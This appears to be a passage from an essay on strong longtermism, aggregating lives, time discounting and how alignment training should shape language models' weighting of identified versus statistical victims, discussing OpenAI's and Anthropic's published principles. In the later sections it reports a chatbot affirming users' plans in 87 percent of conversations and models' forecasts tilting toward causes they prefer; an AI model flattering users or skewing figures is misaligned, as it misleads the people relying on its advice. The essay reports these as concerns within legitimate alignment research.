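In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that nearly all of humanity's life may still lie ahead. Humanity would last another 200,000 years if it survived as long as a typical mammal species, and the Earth could stay habitable for about a billion. If future people matter as much as present people and we can predictably affect their prospects, the effects of our actions on them could easily outweigh everything else. In a 2023 summary of the paper, they argue that the far future is the most important factor both in how good our actions are and in what we should do, even if the far future is taken to begin only a hundred years from now.

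Suppose that 10 billion people will be born in each century for 200,000 years, or 20 trillion in total. Instead of rescuing the child or buying the covers, the council could spend its $1 million on lowering the chance that humanity dies out this year by one in ten billion. The table compares this option with the covers, measured in lives, and counts both the 8 billion people alive today and later births.

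| How lives count | Lower extinction risk | Well covers |
|---|---|---|
| All equally | 2,000 | 3 |
| 1% a year pure time preference | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| The same, but never below 1/500 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| All equally, but causing people to exist counts for nothing | 0.8 | 3 |

The third row shows why, even if Mogensen's defence of discounting is accepted, the interests of people in the far future can still outweigh those of people alive now. The last row shows that someone can reject pure time preference entirely and still reject strong longtermism.

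A major objection is that we are clueless about the far future. The figure of one in ten billion is invented, and nobody could check it. Suppose the council thought its money had a 50.1 percent chance of lowering the risk by that amount and a 49.9 percent chance of raising it by as much. The expected gain would fall from 2,000 lives to 4, and swapping the two percentages would turn it into a loss of 4. The figure of three deaths for the wells can at least come from accident records.

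Greaves and MacAskill considered a similar worry in a 2019 draft and suggested, among other things, reducing the risk of early extinction and funding research into what would help. The objection also applies to ordinary good deeds, since the children the covers save will have descendants whose effects nobody can predict. But a council can justify the covers without counting those effects, while the case for the larger project depends on them.

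### One thousand lives or ten groups of a hundred

Strong longtermism depends on adding up enormous numbers of lives, so it matters whether each additional life should count for less. In the curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models, each additional life does count for less. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, saving 100 people scores 2 and saving 1,000 scores 3.

The trouble is that the result depends on how we group people. Saving 1,000 people in one city scores 3. Saving 100 people in each of ten towns scores 20 if we score each town separately, though the number of lives saved is the same. Even saving 100 people in each of two towns scores 4, more than saving 1,000 in the city. An official could change the ranking of two programmes by redrawing town boundaries, or by reporting results every month instead of every year.

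A base-10 logarithm also gives a score of zero for saving one person. Adding one to the number of people before taking the logarithm fixes this, but the total still depends on how the people are grouped. The thousand people score about 3 as one group, 20 as ten groups of 100, and 301 if we score each person separately.

Always scoring the total number of people saved anywhere, to try to avoid the problem, would make the value of a rescue depend on unrelated events. If other people have already saved 100 lives this year, saving ten more adds 0.041 to the score. If they have saved 10,000, it adds 0.0004. A rescue in Texas would count for about a hundredth as much because hospitals in India had saved more people, even though the trapped child would lose just as much without rescue.

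Some respectable theories give benefits diminishing value, but they apply the idea within each person's life, not to the number of people helped. An extra £100 helps a rich person less than a poor one. As Greaves explains, prioritarians also hold that an improvement in wellbeing matters less when it goes to someone who is already well off. They then add up the results for everyone, so helping two equally badly off people by the same amount counts for twice as much as helping one.

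An additional death sometimes affects other people differently from earlier ones. Losing the last doctor on an island may lead to more deaths than losing the first, and the death of a whole village also destroys its way of life. These effects should count, but they often make later deaths in a series worse, so they do not support a general rule that each death matters less than the one before.

### Tossing a coin

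The philosopher John Taurek rejected adding up lives altogether in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977). Parfit's defence of counting was a reply to this essay. In Taurek's example, you have a drug that can save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin, so that everybody has an even chance of living. He doubted that the death of the five would be worse overall, as opposed to worse for them, because nobody would suffer the five losses combined, just as nobody suffers the combined pain of C. S. Lewis's toothaches.

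The usual objection to tossing a coin is that it gives the extra people no influence on the decision. If one stranger is in danger on each side, tossing a coin seems fair. But if four more people join one side and you still toss the coin, you act exactly as you would have without them. Scanlon tries to answer this objection without adding up losses by using numbers to break ties.

Taurek's argument seriously challenges counting, but it concerns conflicts between people, so it does not describe ordinary scope insensitivity. If one clinic can save ten patients, and another can save the same ten and ninety more at the same cost, there is no conflict and no reason to toss a coin. Someone who valued the two clinics equally would be ignoring ninety people for no reason. Nor does the argument explain why people in the British task allocated so much less per life when they could save thirty-two people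 instead of one. Taurek gives no reason to think that one person's claim to be helped weakens when others are in danger too. In the wells example, tossing Taurek's coin would lead to choosing the covers half the time, so his argument does not support always choosing the child.

A more moderate view, limited aggregation, allows us to add up losses only if each is serious enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Many people who would each lose a leg might outweigh one person who would die, but no number of people with headaches could. Alex Voorhoeve defends a version of this view in "How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?" (2014). He counts a loss as serious enough if a person could reasonably put avoiding it before saving a stranger's life. Someone might be justified in saving their own leg, but not in sparing themselves a headache.

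The view has its own difficulties. Enough headaches might outweigh a broken finger, enough broken fingers a lost leg, and enough lost legs a death. If outweighing is transitive, as being heavier is, then enough headaches should outweigh a death, which the view denies. Defenders have to deny that outweighing is transitive or explain which step fails.

But the limit depends on how much each person would lose, not on how many people would lose it. When everyone on both sides faces death, all the claims are equally strong and limited aggregation adds them in full, so three deaths count three times as much as one. Its supporters can ignore the difference between a thousand headaches and a million when a life is at stake, but not the difference between three deaths and thirty. The shoppers who offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000 ignored the second kind of difference, since every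 bird faced the same death.

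## Which patterns should alignment training keep, and which should it correct?

Philosophers still disagree about concentrated risk and about mild discounts for later generations, but developers cannot wait for them to agree. A model will answer the official who has $1 million even while these questions are unsettled, and leaving its patterns of judgment unchanged is also a choice. Developers could train it to match ordinary human judgment, to match the judgment people would reach on reflection, to apply an impartial standard, or to explain the trade-off and let whoever has to decide weigh it.

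### Matching ordinary judgment

AI developers have no public mandate to revise public morality. A model that weighs lives roughly as most people do will seldom shock the people who rely on it. Ordinary judgment may also contain something that theories have missed. For example, people were rescuing children from wells long before contractualists explained why that might be right.

The aim also looks achievable. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built pairs of life stories from 28 templates, varying details such as income and age at death. They asked roughly 2,900 Americans which life in a pair they would prefer for themselves. They then gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs before publishing the human results, so the model could not have learned them. Two people who read the same pair chose the same life 61 percent of the time. GPT-5.4's choice matched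 that of a randomly chosen person 66 percent of the time, or 68 percent when it reasoned first.

The model did better than a second person partly because its answers were more consistent. When people saw a pair again four weeks later, they repeated their choice 74 percent of the time, while the model repeated its own more than 90 percent. After allowing for this, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the life most people really preferred in 86 percent of pairs without reasoning and 92 percent with it, though each estimate has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

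These choices were about one's own life, not about whom to save. The model predicted people's choices better with reasoning than without, but with reasoning its choices gave a longer life, relative to income, more than twice the weight that people's did. Without reasoning, it favoured the second story in each pair about five times as strongly as people favoured the first.

Even a perfect match with human judgments might be the wrong aim. Abdel Haq and colleagues warn that a model may be copying systematic biases that only look like preferences, and a preference for identified victims could easily be one of these. It is also unclear which human judgment the model should match. Kogut and Ritov's students favoured one child in separate appeals but mostly chose the group when they could help either the child or the group, but not both. A model that matched both results would favour the child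 or the group depending on how the appeals were presented.

Training models to match human judgments would still rule out some of what they do. The human effect of identification is probably around 0.1 or smaller, so a model that gives Rokia far more than the famine victims is not copying the average donor. Matching people has more troubling results when the deaths are in the future. A model that matched Cropper's median respondent would save one person today rather than five people in 25 years. A model that always followed the majority would also ignore the minority's view entirely, and in the life stories about one person in five really preferred the less popular life.

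### Matching judgment on reflection

Suppose a donor gives $10 to treat one child, then learns that the same $10 would have treated eight. If the donor wishes they had known, training a model to copy their first choice is a poor way to respect their values. Developers could instead train the model to match what people would conclude if they had the facts, time to think and both options in front of them. They would not have to choose a moral theory, and the first choice would be a mistake by the donor's own judgment.

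But the conclusions people reach depend on what they reflect on. Law and colleagues' participants extended their moral concern from about 250 years to about 1,000 after an exercise that included arguments for future people. An exercise about children who are hungry today might have shortened that span. Reflection also has no obvious stopping point, and philosophers who have spent years on the trapped miner still disagree.

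But I expect different routes to agree on some patterns. Few people who think about it for long would defend giving less to eight dying children than to one, while many would still defend some priority for the miner. Developers could train models not to give less to the eight, and leave the question of the miner open. To find out where people agree, they would need assemblies whose members hear opposing arguments and talk to one another, which the simulated citizens in Mazeika and colleagues' study did not do.

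### Applying an impartial standard

Officials who spend public money are usually not related to the people whose lives are at stake. Taxpayers can reasonably expect them to count each life equally, whoever the person is and whether or not a newspaper has printed their photograph. An explicit standard is also easy to check, because an outsider can repeat the calculation and find any errors.

Raiyan recommends a similar approach for models that allocate aid. The system prompt would tell the model to reason about "expected impact per dollar, number of beneficiaries, and cost-effectiveness", much like the instruction that closed the gap between Rokia and the statistical victims in experiment 6. Raiyan also advises developers to keep instructions about victims' feelings out of such work and to have models compare cases side by side when possible.

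The advice about comparison relies on very little moral theory, but answering the prompt requires a lot. Suppose that treating a sick child costs $5 in a city and $10 in a remote village. A model that ranks treatments by impact per dollar will recommend treating every child in the city before any child in the village, even if the village children are poorer and have never seen a doctor. Many people would call that unfair. The prompt also doesn't give a discount rate, so the model has to choose one. A death in 100 years counts in full at a rate of zero, but for less than a quarter as much as a death today at 1.5 percent a year. The official might never learn which rate the model used.

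Raiyan describes the models' preference for individual cases as a source of "allocative injustice". On Frick's view, though, it can be right to rescue one miner even if doing so leads to two expected deaths. Stefánsson's approach can also give the miner some priority, although it is impartial in that it gives the same weight to anyone with the same chance of survival. An instruction to be impartial therefore makes the miner's name irrelevant, but it doesn't determine how much the certainty of the miner's death matters.

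### Leaving the weighting to the people who decide

A council answers to voters and can hear from the families who live near the wells. A model can help it by supplying the figures and showing which moral assumptions would change the result. For instance, it might explain that the covers are the better choice unless the council gives a certain death more than three times the weight of an expected one. This fits Daniels's view that a fair public process should settle such disputes, and different councils could reach different answers.

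But the model still has to decide what to present. If an official asks only how to pay for the rescue, mentioning the covers would help the later victims, while leaving them out would help the child. The model's figures may not be neutral either. Betley and colleagues found that some models' estimates favoured the better cause about 90 percent of the time, so a forecast given to the council could reflect the model's preference.

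Deferring to users can also turn into flattering them. In the donation study by Maier and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.5 affirmed the user's plan in 87 percent of conversations. Decisions also affect people who have no part in making them. A child who will be born in year ten cannot attend the council meeting or open a chat window, so leaving the weighting to those present makes that child depend on their goodwill.

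### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's position is closest to leaving the weighting to people. In March 2026, OpenAI said that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In late November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made human control the company's core belief about AI in general.

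OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

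According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the value of minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and the value of care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. The three expected deaths from uncovered wells are foreseeable, and the children who fall in are affected by the choice even if they were born after it was made. So a model could reasonably apply both values to future people. But the words "foreseeable" and "affected" do not determine how much weight to give three uncertain deaths against one certain death.

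The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), included the goal of preventing models from causing serious harm "to users or others". That wording also covers people outside the conversation, but it concerns harm that the model causes, which is different from advising a council on whom to save.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new version that comes closer to a method. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully, as with someone who would later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise such points, but should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual view as a decision the user has already made. It also should not privately decide "what future society should choose", a phrase that concerns who makes the decision, not how much future lives count.

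This approach respects reflection and leaves the decision to people. It suggests that when the official asks only about the rescue, the model should mention the later deaths once, clearly, and then help with whichever option the official picks. I think that is about right for advice, but it is less reassuring when the model acts on its own, for instance by sending payments. Mowshowitz reports that users can now override the principle on controlling and communicating side effects. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The choice between the trapped child and the well covers would make a better example than an angry email.

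Anthropic relies more on character. In *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company is moving away from training Claude to follow a simple list of principles. It has instead written a "constitution", which it treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. The document includes advice on trade-offs, such as balancing honesty with compassion. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A virtuous adviser might favour the child out of compassion or the covers out of fairness, so Claude's answer is hard to predict from this emphasis alone, which makes testing more important.

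Anthropic also argues that publishing the constitution lets people see which of Claude's behaviours are intended. Similarly, if developers published roughly how they want a model to weigh the certain death of one identified person against several expected deaths, anyone who ran the wells experiment could tell whether the model's choices were intended.

### Taking the patterns one at a time

Developers can correct some patterns before choosing among the four aims, because the aims agree about those patterns. Three questions help to identify them. Does a serious ethical theory recognise the difference the model is responding to? Does the response stay the same when the model, or a person, sees both options together? Does it stay the same when the wording changes but the facts do not?

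| Pattern | Recognised by a serious theory? | Survives comparison? | Survives rewording? | What training should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More help for a name or story | Only by theories based on empathy | Mostly not in people; perhaps in models | Doubtful | Correct it when the model divides resources |
| More weight for concentrated risk | Yes, but they disagree about how much | Yes, in one small study of people | Only if it follows each person's own risk | Allow it, and have the model state it |
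| Weak response to the number helped | Hardly any | Often weakens | No | Correct it |
| Less weight for uncertain benefits | Yes, in line with the odds | Any extra dislike of uncertainty mostly fades | It should, if the odds stay the same | Keep it, but count it once |
| Pure time preference | By a few, at a low rate | Often, in people | No | Correct it, but let institutions set a rate |
| Special attention to the person in the conversation | Yes, through duties that come with a role | No direct test | No direct test | Keep it for attention, not for shared resources |

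Comparing two appeals is a useful test because a good reason for helping one child should still hold once the donor has seen the alternative. But comparison can also mislead, because seeing the appeals together may encourage people to count whatever is easy to count and ignore the rest.

Developers need to be careful when they train a model to ignore names and stories, because a story often contains facts that a good adviser should use, such as how ill a child is and what $5 would buy. To target only the irrelevant details, a developer could give the model the same facts about two patients, add a name and a favourite song to one, and train the model until these details no longer change the allocation.

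It is harder to decide whether training should keep a preference for reducing concentrated risk. When people compared Jenni and Loewenstein's two road-safety programmes directly, far more favoured the one for a single interchange than the other. But the same victims can also be described as American drivers, which is a larger group. A trapped miner's own chance of dying does not depend on how the group is described, so if models give extra weight to anything here, it should be to high individual risk. However, training a model to apply one exact weight would unintentionally commit it to an answer on a question that philosophers have not resolved.

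How models treat the number of people helped is the easiest pattern to judge, since even Taurek's argument does not justify ignoring that number when nobody's claims conflict. But developers should train models to respond to the number helped, not the number in need, or they would replace one mistake with another.

Models should account for uncertainty, but they can easily count it twice. An average of three deaths already includes the chance that nobody falls, so a model that takes off another fifth because "the future is uncertain" lowers the estimate to 2.4 for no reason. A specific doubt can justify a lower estimate. If the covers will probably rot after fifteen years, they will prevent about one and a half deaths instead of three, and the official needs to know that.

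The evidence for pure time preference is mixed. Many of Cropper's respondents favoured the present even when comparing two programmes, but the preference often disappeared when Frederick asked the question in other ways. Its best defence, Mogensen's appeal to kinship, does not apply to a model, which has no grandchildren. The model should therefore not apply its own discount rate. Where a government has an official rate, the model can use it and show the undiscounted result alongside.

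Special attention to the user is a different pattern, since it concerns the person asking rather than a victim in a prompt. Doctors owe their patients things they do not owe strangers, and someone who asks a model for help has a reasonable claim on its attention. That claim no longer holds when the user is competing with others for the same money. If a foundation uses a chatbot both to answer applicants' questions and to score their applications, an applicant should not get a higher score for telling it a moving story in conversation.

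### What correction could cost

A correction can close the gap between identified and statistical victims by reducing help overall. In the Rokia study, the short lesson cut the average donation across the two appeals from $2.00 to about $1.31, almost entirely because people gave less to Rokia. Anyone who measured only the difference between the appeals would have called the lesson a success. Raiyan's models also became less generous after a similar lesson, so developers need to track total giving as well as the gap.

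This drawback matters most for gifts. When a council divides a fixed budget, money that does not go to the child goes to somebody else. But a donor who wants to give $50 to a sick child and gets a lecture on cost-effectiveness may give nothing. It would be better for the model to help with the gift and mention another charity only if the donor seems open to one.

Models also differ in which victims they favour. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 gave less to the named child than to the famine victims, so training every model to give more weight to statistical victims would move those two further from equal treatment. Raiyan worries that removing the bias towards identified victims might produce strict utilitarians with no "narrative empathy", which would be a loss in any conversation where a person mainly needs to be understood.

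Correcting pure time preference has a more serious risk. On the figures used earlier for strong longtermism, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten billion saves 2,000 lives on average, nearly all of them in the far future. A model that simply added up lives would advise a government to fund the project by closing a hospital programme that is certain to save 1,900 people this year. A minister who wanted to close the programme for other reasons could get the same advice by making up the one-in-ten-billion estimate.

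Giving later deaths equal weight does not have to lead there. Developers could train a model to count a death in thirty years as much as a death today when accident records or medical evidence support the estimate, and to treat unsupported claims about the far future with great suspicion. They could also keep firm limits on harming people now, regardless of the predicted benefit. These limits would not rule out the well covers, since installing them doesn't require harming the trapped child. But choosing the covers means failing to rescue the child, and people who see little moral difference between harming someone and failing to save them will find the limits less convincing.

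Finally, one developer's decision would affect a great many users. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 councils must each choose between rescuing a trapped child and installing well covers expected to prevent three deaths. If they decide separately and 600 choose the covers, they save 2,200 lives on average. If they all follow a model that favours the covers, they save 3,000. But if the estimate is wrong and each set of covers prevents only half a death on average, the councils save 700 people by deciding separately and 500 by following the model. Disagreement between councils limits the loss when an estimate is wrong, and a model that gives everyone the same answer removes that protection.

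Because a model's habits spread widely, I think alignment training should correct only the mistakes that hardly anyone defends, such as ignoring how many people an option would help, and let users decide how to weigh considerations on which reasonable people disagree. Leaving those mistakes alone would not limit their spread, since untrained habits spread just as widely as trained ones.

### The parent and the aid budget

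Much of the apparent conflict between compassion and impartiality comes from treating every request as the same task. For example, a father who writes to a chatbot from a hospital while his daughter waits for an operation needs it to pay attention to her, use her name, and remember that she is afraid of needles. More children will die of malaria that night than are in the whole hospital, but that shouldn't change the chatbot's reply, because comforting him takes nothing away from them.

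An aid budget is different because every dollar could be spent on something else. If the father's daughter appeared in a funding application, her name and her fear of needles should not change the amount granted. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's idea of care includes following relevant social and professional norms, which fits both cases. People expect a nurse to sit with one patient, but they expect whoever allocates the hospital's beds to be impartial.

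Some requests fall in between. If the father asks for help with a fundraising page, the model should write about his daughter as vividly as the truth allows, because readers know he is speaking for her. If a charity wants an appeal for its general fund, a photograph of one child may be fair if the text makes clear where the money goes. If an official dividing a budget also has a sick child at home, the model may need to be warm about the child while staying strict about the budget in the same reply.

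Human raters who reward sympathy in conversations like the father's might also teach the model to favour whichever funding application has the saddest story. Developers could check for this by adding the same paragraph about a frightened girl to the hospital conversation and to the budget prompt. The paragraph should change the hospital reply a great deal, but it should not change the budget if it contains nothing new about need or cost.

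The council with the trapped child is deciding how to divide a budget. A model advising it well would set out what each option is likely to achieve, including the small chance that the covers save nobody. It would add that most of the later victims have not been born yet, and that their deaths should not count for less because of this. If the council wanted a recommendation, the model could suggest the covers and explain how much extra weight the council would have to give a certain death for the rescue to be the better choice.

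The model should also check whether the council can pay for both the rescue and the well covers. Strangers gave generously to Jessica McClure's family, and people don't give like that for well covers. The council might be able to pay for the rescue today and ask the public to help refill the fund. It couldn't count on donations, because the response to Jessica was exceptional, but a model that had learned only to ignore the pull of a single child might never suggest asking for them.

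The child's mother may also be using the same model from beside the well. If she asks whether the council could spend the money on something else, the model should tell her the truth. But it has no reason to argue for the covers, because she isn't dividing the money.
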